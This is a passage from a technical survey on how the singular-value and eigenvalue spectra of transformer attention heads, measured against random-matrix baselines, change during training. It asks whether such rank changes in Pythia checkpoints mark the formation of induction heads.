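For one head's $W_Q$ in Pythia-160M, $n = 64$ and $m = 768$, so the range is 0.71 to 1.29. Values outside it suggest learned structure. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) tested this on BERT, Pythia-410M and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by comparing singular vectors with the main directions in the models' activations. The overlap was much greater for vectors whose singular values fell outside the range. In some feed-forward matrices this was true below the range as well as above it, so a learned direction can also have an unusually small singular value.

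A QK product needs a different baseline, because multiplying two random matrices spreads the singular values out. Hayase, Collins and Karakida, in *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention*, point out that when the head is as wide as the model, the product follows the Fuss–Catalan family of distributions instead. For heads narrower than the model, Burda, Jarosz and colleagues (2010), in *Eigenvalues and Singular Values of Products of Rectangular Gaussian Random Matrices*, derived an equation for the limiting spectrum. It implies a simple formula for the participation ratio of an untrained QK product:

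$$\frac{d_{head}}{1 + 2\, d_{head}/d_{model}}.$$

This gives 55 out of 64 for Pythia-160M and 205 out of 256 for Pythia-1B, so heads in the two models start at different fractions of their maximum. For Pythia-160M, the same equation gives singular values between 0.61 and 1.43 when their mean square is 1. Using the Marchenko–Pastur upper limit of 1.29 would therefore wrongly identify some directions as learned at step 0. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* also reports singular values above the Marchenko–Pastur limit in simulations at GPT-2's dimensions.

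| Count for a head with 64 directions | All values equal | One value tripled | Untrained QK product, width 768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 64 | 62.8 | about 62.6 |
| Entropy of squared values | 64 | 54.7 | about 59 |
| Participation ratio | 64 | 36 | about 55 |
| Stable rank | 64 | 8 | about 31 |

The head with one tripled value has almost the same effective rank as an untrained head, but a clearly different stable rank.

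Eigenvalues need their own baseline. The nonzero eigenvalues of $W_Q^T W_K$ are those of the 64 by 64 matrix $W_K W_Q^T$. In an untrained head, each entry of this smaller matrix is a sum of 768 random products, so the matrix closely resembles one with independent Gaussian entries, known as a Ginibre matrix. The eigenvalues of a large Ginibre matrix evenly fill a disc in the complex plane. The eigenvalues of an untrained head in Pythia-160M are only 18 per cent denser at the centre than at the rim, according to the formula of Burda and colleagues.

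An untrained head therefore has many complex eigenvalues. One of Li's measures of directionality divides the sum of the eigenvalues' imaginary parts, ignoring sign, by the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values. To find its baseline for GPT-2, Li kept each head's singular values but randomised the directions, and got 0.608. At step 0, the median head measured 0.61 in both Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, which supports using this baseline for real checkpoints.

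Singular values and eigenvalues can give different impressions of the same model. In *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, most GPT-2 heads have a participation ratio near the random value. Li found that 141 of GPT-2's 144 heads differed from the random baseline by more than two standard deviations on at least one of two directionality measures. Part of the contrast may come from the criteria, since the first is a visual comparison and the second a statistical threshold. But we would also expect this contrast if training had mostly rearranged directions without changing the singular values.

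### Baselines for later checkpoints

Training changes the overall size of the weights, so a baseline computed from the variance at step 0 soon stops fitting. Staats and colleagues recalculated the Marchenko–Pastur range from each matrix's own variance. However, strong learned directions add to that variance, which widens the range and makes them harder to detect.

Another option is to shuffle the entries of the trained matrix, which keeps their values but destroys their arrangement. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) does this and also fits a power law to the largest eigenvalues. Some of the shuffled matrices still had eigenvalues far above the Marchenko–Pastur range, so shuffling doesn't always produce a clean random baseline. For a QK product, the shuffling has to come before the multiplication, on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ separately. Shuffling the product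 itself would destroy its low rank and produce as many as 768 nonzero singular values instead of 64.

### When a learned direction leaves the random bulk

Suppose training adds a single direction to a random matrix, so that $W_Q$ becomes $X + \theta u v^T$. Here $X$ is random, $v$ is a direction in the residual stream, $u$ is the query direction it produces, and $\theta$ is the strength of the link. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved that in large matrices the addition produces a separate singular value only if

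$$\theta > c^{1/4}.$$

The new value then appears at

$$\frac{\sqrt{(1 + \theta^2)(c + \theta^2)}}{\theta}.$$

For a 64 by 768 matrix, the threshold is 0.54. At $\theta = 1$, the new singular value is 1.47, a little above the bulk's edge of 1.29. The matching singular vector recovers $v$ only partly, with a squared overlap of 0.46.

Below the threshold, the largest singular value stays at the edge and its vectors carry almost no information about $u$ or $v$, but the head can still use the direction. At $\theta = 0.5$, an input of length one along $v$ produces an extra 0.5 along $u$, while the random weights produce a response of total length 0.29, spread over all 64 dimensions. If we already knew $u$ and $v$, we could measure the link directly from the weights, because the random contribution to that measurement is typically only 0.04. The spectrum is a weaker detector because it is computed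 without knowledge of $u$ and $v$. If a direction strengthens gradually, the head's behaviour may therefore begin to change before the direction is detectable in the spectrum.

These numbers are for $W_Q$ alone. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi also give a general threshold for other kinds of random matrix, but they assume the planted direction is independent of the random part. In a QK product, a new direction in $W_Q$ is multiplied by $W_K$, and that direction comes from gradients that depend on the current weights.

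The threshold also scales with the size of the random part. If weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, halves the random part of $W_Q$, the threshold falls from 0.54 to 0.27. A direction whose strength has stayed at 0.5 would then emerge from the bulk, and its emergence would mark when the noise shrank rather than when the head learned it.

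## Why learning a circuit should change the spectrum

Induction circuits have to work on many different tokens, so they fit poorly with the common assumption that a weight matrix loses rank when a circuit forms. The reasoning behind that assumption is that random weights use all their directions about equally, while a learned mechanism should need only a few. Theory gives an estimate of how many directions each part of an induction circuit needs and of the order in which those directions grow.

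### Weights as stored pairs

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, treat a weight matrix as a memory for pairs of vectors. To make a matrix turn the direction $u_i$ into the direction $v_i$, we add the outer product $v_i u_i^T$, which has rank one. Storing many pairs gives

$$W = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v_i u_i^T,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the strength of each pair. If the $u_i$ have length one and are at right angles to each other, and the same holds for the $v_i$, the singular values of $W$ are the sizes of the strengths. The rank is then the number of pairs, and so is the effective rank if all the strengths are equal. Random vectors in many dimensions come close to this. In 128 dimensions, the size Bietti and colleagues used in most experiments, two of them typically overlap by about 0.09.

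Gradient descent produces sums of this kind. Bietti and colleagues showed that when a single matrix is trained between fixed embeddings, the result is a multiple of the initial matrix, $W_0$, plus a weighted sum of outer products, each joining the input embedding of one token, $w_E(i)$, to the output embedding of another, $w_U(j)$. The random matrix $W_0$ hardly affects behaviour, because it gives any particular pair a score near zero. But it has full rank, so it strongly affects the spectrum. The trained matrix can therefore recall stored pairs while its spectrum still looks random, as the detection threshold for a single planted direction also implies.

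### How many pairs an induction circuit needs

Bietti and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of 256 characters from an alphabet of 65. Within a sequence, each of a few "trigger" characters was always followed by the same character. That successor was chosen anew for each sequence, so the model had to look back to find it. A two-layer model learned to predict the successors with over 99 per cent accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence and 95 per cent when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55 per cent.

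They then simplified the model until only three attention matrices needed training. An induction circuit in this model consists of three sums:

$$W_K^1 = \sum_{t=2}^{T} p_t\, p_{t-1}^T, \qquad W_K^2 = \sum_{k \in Q} w_E(k)\,\bigl(W_O^1 W_V^1 w_E(k)\bigr)^T, \qquad W_O^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{N} w_U(k)\,\bigl(W_V^2 w_E(k)\bigr)^T.$$

Here $p_t$ is the embedding of position $t$, $T$ is the sequence length, $Q$ is the set of possible triggers and $N$ is the number of tokens. The first sum makes each position attend to the previous one. The second matches the current token to what the previous-token head wrote, and the third copies the attended token to the output. The query matrices are fixed to the identity, so each $W_K$ acts as an entire QK circuit.

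| Stored sum | Pairs | Rank in the 128-dimensional model |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token matching, $W_K^1$ | one per position after the first: 255 | at most 128 |
| Key-query matching, $W_K^2$ | one per possible trigger: 5 if there are five fixed triggers, up to 65 if they vary | 5, or up to 65 |
| Copying, $W_O^2$ | one per token: 65 | 65 |

The same matching mechanism can thus be narrow or broad, depending on the data. The attention patterns agree with this count. The induction head responded only to the trigger characters when these were fixed, but to any repeated character when they varied. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads in language models also work on random tokens, so we should expect those heads to match broadly.

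The count for the previous-token head depends on how the model encodes position. If every position has its own vector, as here, the head needs one pair per position. Pythia instead rotates queries and keys by position, so a head could use one fixed query and one fixed key, with angles chosen so that they line up when the tokens are one position apart. The QK product then needs only rank one, or can be zero if the fixed vectors come from the query and key biases.

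Copying should be broad in any model, but a head in Pythia-160M has only 64 dimensions for some 50,000 tokens, so its rank can't exceed 64 however many tokens it copies. Bietti and colleagues showed that a product of two narrow matrices can still store the same pairs approximately, as long as the compressed vectors stay nearly at right angles. Before training, the product's effective rank is already about 62.6, so learning to copy can barely raise it. Its stable rank starts at about 31 and has more room to rise.

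These counts are smaller when the pairs have unequal strengths. Bietti and colleagues derive a gradient in which each output token is weighted by how often it is the right answer, so training strengthens the pairs for frequent tokens first. If 65 pairs had strengths of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the effective rank would be 29 and the stable rank 1.6. Both would rise as the pairs for rarer tokens caught up in strength.

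### Why directions grow one after another

The clearest account of timing comes from networks with no nonlinear steps. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied a network that multiplies its input by two weight matrices in turn. They assumed uncorrelated inputs and initial weights already aligned with the structure of the data. Each singular value $u$ of the product of the two matrices then grows independently:

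$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s - u), \qquad u(t) = \frac{s\, e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/u_0}.$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the matching input-output correlation in the data, $u_0$ is the starting value and $\tau$ sets the unit of time. Growth is slow at first because each matrix's gradient has the other matrix as a factor, and both matrices start small. Growth then speeds up, and $u$ levels off as it approaches $s$.

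Suppose two directions grow from 0.001 to strengths of 3 and 1. With $\tau = 1$, the stronger one reaches half its final strength at time 1.3 and the weaker at 3.5. The climb from 10 to 90 per cent of final strength takes 0.7 for the stronger direction and 2.2 for the weaker, which leaves a short plateau between the two climbs. If both start at one millionth, they reach half strength at 2.5 and 6.9, but each climb takes as long as before, so the plateau is much longer. Smaller initial weights therefore make learning look more like a series of steps. In simulations, linear networks with small random weights followed the formula closely, and a nonlinear network behaved similarly on the same task.

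This is also the best theoretical reason to hope for an early warning. The weaker direction grows tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, in the first third of the time it takes to reach half its final value, while its contribution to the loss falls by less than 2 per cent. Someone plotting singular values on a logarithmic scale would see this growth before the loss fell much. But in a real model, the random part of the weights would hide such a small value.

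Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, derived the same kind of growth for a one-layer transformer without softmax that learns to do linear regression from examples in its context. The product of the query-key matrix and the output matrix along an input direction grows on a time scale inversely proportional to the square of the variance in that direction, so a direction with twice the variance grows about four times as fast. They proposed tracking the effective rank of ordinary transformers during training to look for similar stages.

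### Rank can fall and then rise

*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin et al., 2023) proves a version of this result for transformers with softmax attention. In each stage, the loss stays almost flat for a time proportional to $\log(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the scale of the initial weights. It then drops quickly, and the rank of one head's QK or OV product rises by at most one.

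The proof needs strong assumptions: the attention matrices are diagonal and are the only weights trained, the initial weights are very small, the learning rate is infinitesimal, and no two directions finish growing at the same moment. It also excludes losses that make the weights grow without limit, which can happen with cross-entropy.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues then trained ordinary vision transformers and GPT-2 with the Adam optimiser and without these restrictions. The stable rank of the difference between each product and its initial value rose gradually and stayed low compared with that of the initial matrix. In a vision transformer, smaller initial weights made the steps clearer. They did not study induction heads, and they point out that the trained weights themselves need not have low rank.

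Other theoretical work finds that rank falls during training. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) analyses transformers with small initial weights and finds that the query and key matrices stay small while the other weights train. Once they start to grow, they collapse towards low rank, provided the other weights change little in the meantime. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) likewise finds that the other weights first line up along a single direction. The query and key matrices hardly change in this stage, because the leading term of their gradient is zero when all weights are near zero.

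These results are compatible. Suppose a head starts with 64 singular values of 1, and training raises them to 10 one at a time:

| Directions grown | Effective rank of the weights | Stable rank of the weights | Rank of the change, by either measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| 1 | 53 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 10 | 35 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 40 | 48 | 40 | 40 |
| 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

The rank of the weight change only rises as more directions are learned. The stable rank of the weights themselves drops at once and then climbs, while their effective rank falls more slowly and recovers later. Whether a study finds that learning lowers or raises the effective rank therefore depends on whether it covers only the first ten directions or only the later ones.

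The steps also depend on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses an idealised form of Muon, an optimiser whose updates are about equally large in every direction. With this idealised form, a transformer with linear attention learns all its heads at the same time instead of one after another.

### Copying comes first in small models

Bietti and colleagues tested the order in which the induction circuit's matrices learn by freezing some of them for the first 300 steps. For each matrix, they measured the share of pairs for which it gave the correct partner the highest score. The two matching matrices learned nothing while the copying matrix was frozen. The copying matrix still learned its pairs when they froze the matching matrices, although the model's accuracy stayed poor. The second layer's matching matrix was easier to learn with the previous-token matrix frozen than the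 previous-token matrix was with the second layer's matching matrix frozen.

Before training, the second head attends about equally to every earlier token, so it outputs an average of them. That average always includes the correct answer, while other tokens are no more common than usual, which is enough signal for the head to learn copying. Once copying works, attending more to the right position improves the prediction, so training can improve the matching matrix. The previous-token head forms last. Bietti and colleagues also proved that one gradient step on each matrix in this order can build the circuit, in a simplified setting with one trigger and unlimited data. The proof fixes the order in advance, so the freezing experiment is better evidence for it.

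When all the matrices trained together, copying improved early, but the model's in-context predictions improved only slightly until the matching matrices had improved too. A change in the OV spectrum could therefore appear well before the behaviour. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) supports both the early timing and the breadth of copying. In its one-layer model, which receives each token together with the previous one, the value matrix learns to copy every token in the vocabulary while attention is still nearly uniform.

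### Three parameters, many singular values

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a whole training run can stay within a few dimensions of weight space. The two-layer model it studies sees $N$ item-label pairs, then one of the items again, and has to give its label. Items and labels are random $D$-dimensional vectors. The model stores the output of each layer in separate coordinates and has $28D^2$ weights. These weights can move in only 19 independent ways if they all start at zero, the data have no preferred direction, and each update averages over all possible data.

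In experiments, three of these 19 parameters ended up much larger than the rest: one for attending from each label to its item, one for matching and one for copying. Training only these three produced almost the same loss curve, but the circuit appeared slightly sooner.

A change confined to a few dimensions of weight space can still have full rank. Each of the three parameters multiplies either an identity matrix or a matrix that swaps two halves of a vector, and both have full rank. As a parameter grows, $D$ singular values grow together, so that part of the matrix gets larger while its effective rank and stable rank stay the same. In the diagonal model, singular values grow one at a time. They grow together here because no item is more common or more useful than another. Ordinary text is very uneven in this respect, so real heads probably fall between the two cases.

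The matching part of this circuit would not show up in the eigenvalues. It maps the coordinates the first layer writes to onto those that hold the token itself, but not the reverse. With the other parameters at zero, all of its eigenvalues are therefore zero, although it has $D$ equal nonzero singular values.

Muşat and colleagues also proved that copying emerges first, then matching, then the first layer. The time to copying grows in proportion to $N$, and the time to the complete circuit in proportion to $N^2$. For this result, they assumed that only the three parameters are trained, the inputs are at right angles to each other, and the answer always comes from the last pair.

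Two observations from language models disagree with these results. First, Xu found that in Pythia-1B, the heads that would become previous-token heads already had a strong attention pattern at step 512, before any head passed the test for induction, so the first layer was not the last to form. Natural text probably makes the previous token useful for more than induction, which is its only use in these tasks. Second, the formula from Aoyama and colleagues implies that the number of steps before onset falls with context length $C$, in proportion to $C^{-0.62}$. One likely reason is that language models learn from a prediction at every token, while this model gets only one per sequence.

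### What makes the drop sudden

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) tested which parts of the circuit cause the sudden fall in the loss. Its two-layer attention-only model saw two images of handwritten characters, each with a random label, and then had to label a repeat of one of them. The loss stayed on a long plateau while the model guessed between the two labels, then fell when it learned to choose the correct one.

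The team kept one second-layer head active and "clamped" parts of the computation, replacing them with their ideal outputs throughout training. With nothing clamped, the drop in loss took about 200,000 steps. Supplying a perfect previous-token attention pattern changed little. Supplying everything the first layer does shortened the drop to about 75,000 steps, but it was still sudden. The loss fell smoothly with no plateau when the team clamped everything except copying, and nearly smoothly when they clamped everything except the second layer's matching.

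Singh and colleagues concluded that the first-layer, matching and copying subcircuits interact. They illustrated this with a model that learns the product of three vectors. With two vectors fixed at their final values, the third learns smoothly, but when all three start small, each slows the others down. The same effect produces plateaus in the linear network. Because the three subcircuits depend on different matrices, the spectra of those matrices could change while the loss is still flat. However, the clamping experiments measure how fast each subcircuit learns with the others already in place, so they don't show how far each one gets during the plateau of a normal run.

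More kinds of character in the data delayed the matching subcircuit but not the copying subcircuit, and more labels delayed copying but not matching. Extra characters add stored pairs to the QK product, and extra labels add them to the OV product.

When all the second-layer heads were active, several learned induction. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the others together could still perform induction. The spectral change may therefore be spread over several heads.

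*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) shows how attention heads can divide up their work. In its task, the next token depends on three groups of earlier positions, some more important than others. By step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the most important group. By step 300, one had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000, each head attended mainly to a different group. When the groups were equally important, the model learned one first, then the other two together.

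While one head moved to a new group, the value matrices of the other heads shifted in the opposite direction to cancel unwanted parts of its output. A head's OV spectrum can therefore change because of what another head is learning.

### Predictions for checkpoints

If the order in the small models carries over, the OV product of a future induction head should change before its QK product, and both should start to change before its prefix-matching score rises. If the QK product changes first in most heads, that would count against this prediction. For previous-token heads, the Pythia evidence is a better guide than the theory, so any change in their spectra should have begun by step 512.

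The stable rank of an induction head's QK product should fall sharply when the first strong direction emerges, then recover. The effective rank should change less. Both should mostly rise when measured on the difference from step 0. That rise should be a single jump if the directions grow together, as in the model of Muşat and colleagues, or gradual if they grow in order of usefulness.

A QK product whose rank falls and stays low is more likely to belong to another kind of head than to an induction head. An attention sink needs only one query direction and one key direction that picks out the first token, and a previous-token head in a model with rotary positions may need just as few. To test this, researchers would have to compare induction heads with other heads in the same layer at the same training steps and track the size of each product, which the rank measures ignore.

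Small models allow a more direct test. Adding possible triggers while keeping everything else fixed should raise the effective rank of the change in the QK product, and adding labels should do the same for the OV product. If the spectra did not respond, they would be reflecting something other than the stored pairs, even if they changed when the circuit formed.

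## Effective rank of attention heads in public checkpoints

The rank of attention heads changes early in training, and the change probably overlaps with the formation of induction heads. But the change occurs in most heads, including some that can't be induction heads. Most studies that tracked rank across checkpoints were designed for other purposes, and the one that covers every head of a Pythia model doesn't include data on what each head does.

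### All 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B

*Training Dynamics of Transformer Attention Heads*, an unfinished blog analysis, tracks the stable rank and spectral entropy of every head's QK product across the public checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. Spectral entropy is the logarithm of the entropy-based effective rank. The model has 24 layers of 16 heads, and each head has 128 dimensions.

In the first layer, both measures drop suddenly early in training. Most heads reach their minimum before step 20,000, then recover slowly and level off. The depth and speed of the drop vary widely, and a few heads never recover. The post reports the same pattern for most heads in the model, with exceptions in particular layers. In four heads it examines closely, one singular value dominates almost immediately, others then catch up, and the spectrum later narrows again.

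We would expect this shape if one strong direction emerged first and others followed. The analysis has no random-matrix baseline, but the equation for products of random matrices gives an untrained head in this model a stable rank of about 68 out of 128, so the rank can fall substantially during training.

The stable rank can also reverse its trend simply because the top two singular directions swap places in the ranking. This may have happened in one head in the middle of the network. Its largest singular value peaked at about step 30,000 and began to fall while the second kept rising. When the two came close, both trends reversed, and the stable rank changed course at about the same time. The singular vectors would show whether the directions swapped, but the post does not yet include that check.

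The dates are too loose to compare closely with induction:

| Event in Pythia | Step |
|---|---|
| Prefix matching starts to rise, from the fitted formula | about 400 |
| First head passes Xu's induction threshold, Pythia-1B | 512 to 1,000 |
| Learning-rate warm-up ends | 1,430 |
| Attention sinks make up 11 per cent of heads, Pythia-1B | 3,000 |
| Attention sinks make up 30 per cent of heads, Pythia-1B | 10,000 |
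| Function-vector heads appear | about 16,000 |
| Stable rank reaches its minimum in most heads, Pythia-1.4B | before 20,000 |

Step 20,000 is 42 billion tokens into training. The description would fit a head whose stable rank reached its minimum at step 700 or at step 19,000, so we can't tell whether the minimum comes before, during or after induction heads form.

The first-layer result is more informative about specificity. An induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer, so none of the 16 first-layer heads can be one. Some may be previous-token heads, but probably not all of them are. An early drop in stable rank is therefore not specific to induction.

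A drop could still be deeper or better timed in induction heads than in others. The post sorts heads into two broad types by the shape of their curves, but does not establish whether the types have different functions. Its code and data are public, so the main remaining step is to run the induction test on the same checkpoints.

### Output weights don't pick out induction heads

Xu classified heads by function, but measured a different matrix, the output matrix $W_O$. In an exploratory analysis of 640 heads from Pythia-1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, Xu compared each head's $W_O$ with the diversity of what the head writes. The diversity measure, from Xu's companion paper *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), is an entropy-based count of the directions in a head's outputs across a batch of test sequences. A head that writes along the same direction for every sequence scores 1.

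At the end of training, heads with more diverse outputs tended to have output matrices with a higher stable rank. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orderings matched exactly, was 0.32 over all heads, 0.16 in Pythia, 0.28 in OLMo and 0.38 in OLMoE. In Pythia, output diversity correlated more strongly with the largest singular value (−0.55) than with the stable rank, so heads with one very strong output direction tended to have less diverse outputs.

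The link also held for changes during training. Heads whose outputs became more diverse tended to gain stable rank, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.39. But output diversity and stable rank often moved in opposite directions within an individual head, so neither could be used as a proxy for the other.

None of the weight measures predicted how strongly a head showed the induction pattern, and no correlation was larger than 0.29 in either direction. Xu concludes that these spectra are related to how much varied computation a head does, not to which computation it does.

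That agrees with the evidence from Pythia-1.4B, but it doesn't rule out a signal specific to induction, partly because there are very few induction heads. Xu counts three in the final circuit of Pythia-1B, which has 128 heads in total. Even if those three had the highest stable ranks in the model and the other heads were in random order, the rank correlation would be only about 0.07. Comparing the three heads with others in their layers would be a better test.

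The choice of $W_O$ is another problem, because the induction pattern depends on the QK circuit and $W_O$ belongs to the OV circuit. Unlike the full OV product, $W_O$ can also change without changing what the head does.

Output matrices may also be the wrong place to look for learned structure. At several points in training, Staats and colleagues repeated their comparison of singular vectors with activations for one middle layer of Pythia-410M. By step 1,000, the strongest directions in all six types of matrix had begun to line up with the activations. The alignment later grew in the query, key and value matrices but faded in the output matrix, whose singular values ended up within the range expected of a random matrix. Xu's result is therefore weak evidence about QK products. The early alignment in all six types, including the feed-forward matrices, also shows that learning is widespread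 by step 1,000.

Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026), in *Diffract*, tested whether spectra could identify the heads that matter in later training, rather than those that matter for induction. They trained models further on mathematics and other specialised text, then reset heads to their earlier weights one after another. Ordering the heads by simple properties of their weight matrices worked about as well as ordering them at random, so here too a generic measure failed to identify the important heads.

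### Whole matrices change slowly

In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a 125-million-parameter model on 100 million words to study how it learns grammar, and tracked its query, key, value and output matrices. Each matrix is 768 by 768 and combines all 12 heads in a layer. A matrix's effective rank is the smallest number of singular values whose squares account for 99 per cent of the total.

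This count fell steadily from about 590 at the start to between 550 and 575 by step 30,000, in every layer and every type of matrix. A random matrix of this size has a count of about 592, so training lowered it by only 3 to 7 per cent.

The change is small partly because of the formula. If a random 768 by 768 matrix gained one singular value three times as large as its previous largest, the 99 per cent count would fall by about three, while the stable rank would fall from 192 to 22. Manna and colleagues' measure could therefore easily miss a new direction in a single head.

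Other statistics changed less smoothly. The overall sizes of the matrices began to differ between layers around steps 4,000 to 6,000, close to when many of the model's grammatical preferences formed. The condition number, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, spiked as high as a million in some layers during the first 10,000 steps. But the smallest singular value of a random square matrix is close to zero, so small changes in it can cause large spikes.

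Manna and colleagues didn't test for induction heads. They also list a warm-up of 32,000 steps for a run of 30,800, which would mean the learning rate was still rising when training ended. The timing of these changes therefore can't be carried over to Pythia.

### A sharp fall in a redesigned model

The most dramatic fall in rank comes from a model with an unusual form of attention. Jamil and Kapadia (2026), in *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention*, split the matrix $A$ of attention scores between tokens into two parts:

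$$R = \frac{A - A^T}{2}, \qquad F = \frac{A + A^T}{2}.$$

The "routing" part, $R$, measures how much more one token attends to another than the other way round. The "filtering" part, $F$, measures how relevant the two tokens are to each other regardless of direction. Jamil and Kapadia built models that keep $R$ but replace $F$ with a single number per token in each head. They define effective rank as the sum of the singular values divided by the largest.

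In the 355-million-parameter model without layer normalisation, the routing rank of the first layer fell from about 100 at step 1,000 to 4.58 at step 4,000. It finished at 2, the lowest possible value for a nonzero matrix of this kind. The last layer settled at about 20 by step 4,000. The share of layers with a rank of 5 or less then grew from half to 92 per cent by step 23,000.

This shows that rank can collapse quickly during training, but it isn't evidence about induction, because Jamil and Kapadia didn't test for induction heads and the steepest reported fall was in the first layer, where none can form. The pattern also depends on the design, since routing rank was highest in the middle layers, instead of rising towards the last, in smaller models with ordinary attention or with layer normalisation added to the new design. Jamil and Kapadia give a warm-up of 2,000 steps for their 125-million-parameter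 models. If the larger model used the same schedule, its warm-up ended during the collapse.

In their measurements of five ordinary pretrained models, the routing rank computed from the weights was two to seven times the rank of the scores on real text. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) found a similar gap for the full scores. In three models with 128 dimensions per head, the typical head's weights needed 66 to 75 directions to reach a fixed share of the variance, while its scores on text needed only 10 or 11. A circuit could therefore change how a head handles real text without changing the rank of its weights much.

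### Warm-up, weight decay, sinks and checkpoint spacing

Several other processes could produce an early change in rank. The most serious alternative explanation for Pythia is learning-rate warm-up, during which the size of the updates grows from near zero to its maximum. In Pythia's published configuration, warm-up takes up the first 1 per cent of training and ends at step 1,430. Induction heads start to form before that step and are still forming around it.

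The learning rate summed over steps 512 to 1,000 is nearly three times its sum over the first 512 steps. Any spectral quantity that depends on how far the weights have moved could therefore change sharply in that interval, which is also when the first induction heads appear in Pythia-1B.

Warm-up doesn't seem to determine when induction begins, as Olsson and colleagues' smeared-key experiment already suggested. In every model Aoyama and colleagues trained, warm-up lasted for the first 10 million tokens. With a context of 1,024 tokens, their formula puts the onset of induction at about 46 million tokens for a batch size of 16 and 407 million for a batch size of 512. The weight spectrum could still follow the learning rate, even if the onset of induction doesn't.

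To test whether warm-up or induction explains the drop in stable rank, researchers could measure it in runs where induction begins at different times. If the drop stayed near the end of warm-up while the onset of induction moved, warm-up would be the better explanation. They could also prevent the circuit from forming. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads didn't emerge when only 30 per cent of training chunks contained a repeated pair of tokens, even though batch size and context length were unchanged. If stable rank also dropped in that model, induction could not be the cause of that drop.

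Weight decay is easier to rule out as the cause of an early drop in effective rank. In Pythia-1.4B, it removes less than 1 per cent of a weight's size in the first 1,000 steps, which is too little to explain the drop. But its effect accumulates, and it can lower the rank without any new learning if the random part of a matrix shrinks while gradients maintain the learned directions. A test of later changes should therefore include a run without weight decay. With existing checkpoints, researchers could instead estimate how much of the initial random matrix remains at each step.

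Attention sinks are a more plausible cause of the later minima, since they may need very few directions. Xu found no sinks in Pythia-1B at step 512, but almost a third of its heads were sinks by step 10,000. None appeared in the first four layers at any checkpoint. If Pythia-1.4B behaves similarly, sinks can't explain the drop in its first layer, but they could explain low ranks in later layers.

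The control is to classify every head at every checkpoint and compare induction heads with sinks in the same layer. OLMo 1B is useful because most of its sinks formed after 117 billion tokens, long after its first induction heads. Borodin and colleagues saw matrices with unusually low effective rank appear at around 100 billion tokens in models with the similar OLMo 2 architecture. That is close to when the sinks formed in OLMo 1B, but they didn't classify the heads. Their measurements at 20, 100 and 400 billion tokens also come from separate training runs, and the first run ends after induction heads would normally have formed.

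A drop in rank, the first induction heads and much of the warm-up can all fall between Pythia's public checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000. The retrained Pythia-160M would help date these events more precisely, as would the retrained Pythia-14M from *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. Repeating the comparison with different random seeds would help less, because Aoyama and colleagues found that the onset of induction barely varied across three seeds. Changing the batch size moves the onset much further, so it would better test whether the change in the spectrum moves too.

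## Weight tests designed for induction circuits

Looking for the known parts of an induction circuit is a better way to find one in the weights than tracking a head's rank, which almost any learning can change. The parts are an OV circuit that copies, a link between two heads, and a QK circuit that matches the current token with the one before the attended position. Tests for these parts identify the right heads fairly well in trained models. Across checkpoints, however, signs of these parts appear at about the same time as the behaviour, and in small experiments the circuit still formed when researchers suppressed the expected sign.

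### Copying as positive eigenvalues

To measure copying, Elhage and colleagues followed a head's OV circuit all the way from input tokens to logits, using the product $W_U W_{OV} W_E$. Here $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. An eigenvector of this product is a weighted set of tokens, such as plural words. If its eigenvalue is positive, attending to those tokens raises the logits of the same tokens. The measure of copying is

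$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|},$$

which is 1 if every eigenvalue is positive and −1 if every one is negative. A random matrix scores near 0 because its positive and negative eigenvalues roughly balance. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that this measure agreed well with their behavioural copying score.

A high value can hide exceptions. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -3 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

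has eigenvalues of 1 and 2, so it scores 1, but the second token lowers its own logit by 1. This can happen because the eigenvectors are not at right angles to each other.

A bigger problem is that many heads copy without being induction heads. Elhage and colleagues judged that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying, and a one-layer model can't form an ordinary induction head. Positive OV eigenvalues are therefore evidence of induction only alongside evidence from the QK circuit. They might still be an early sign, since copying formed first in the small models that Bietti and colleagues studied. Olsson and colleagues tracked QK measures during training, as did Li, but neither study tracked OV eigenvalues, so their work doesn't show whether language models follow the same order.

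### K-composition as overlap between heads

The K-composition score measures how strongly a later head's keys read what an earlier head wrote:

$$C = \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}} \rVert_F}.$$

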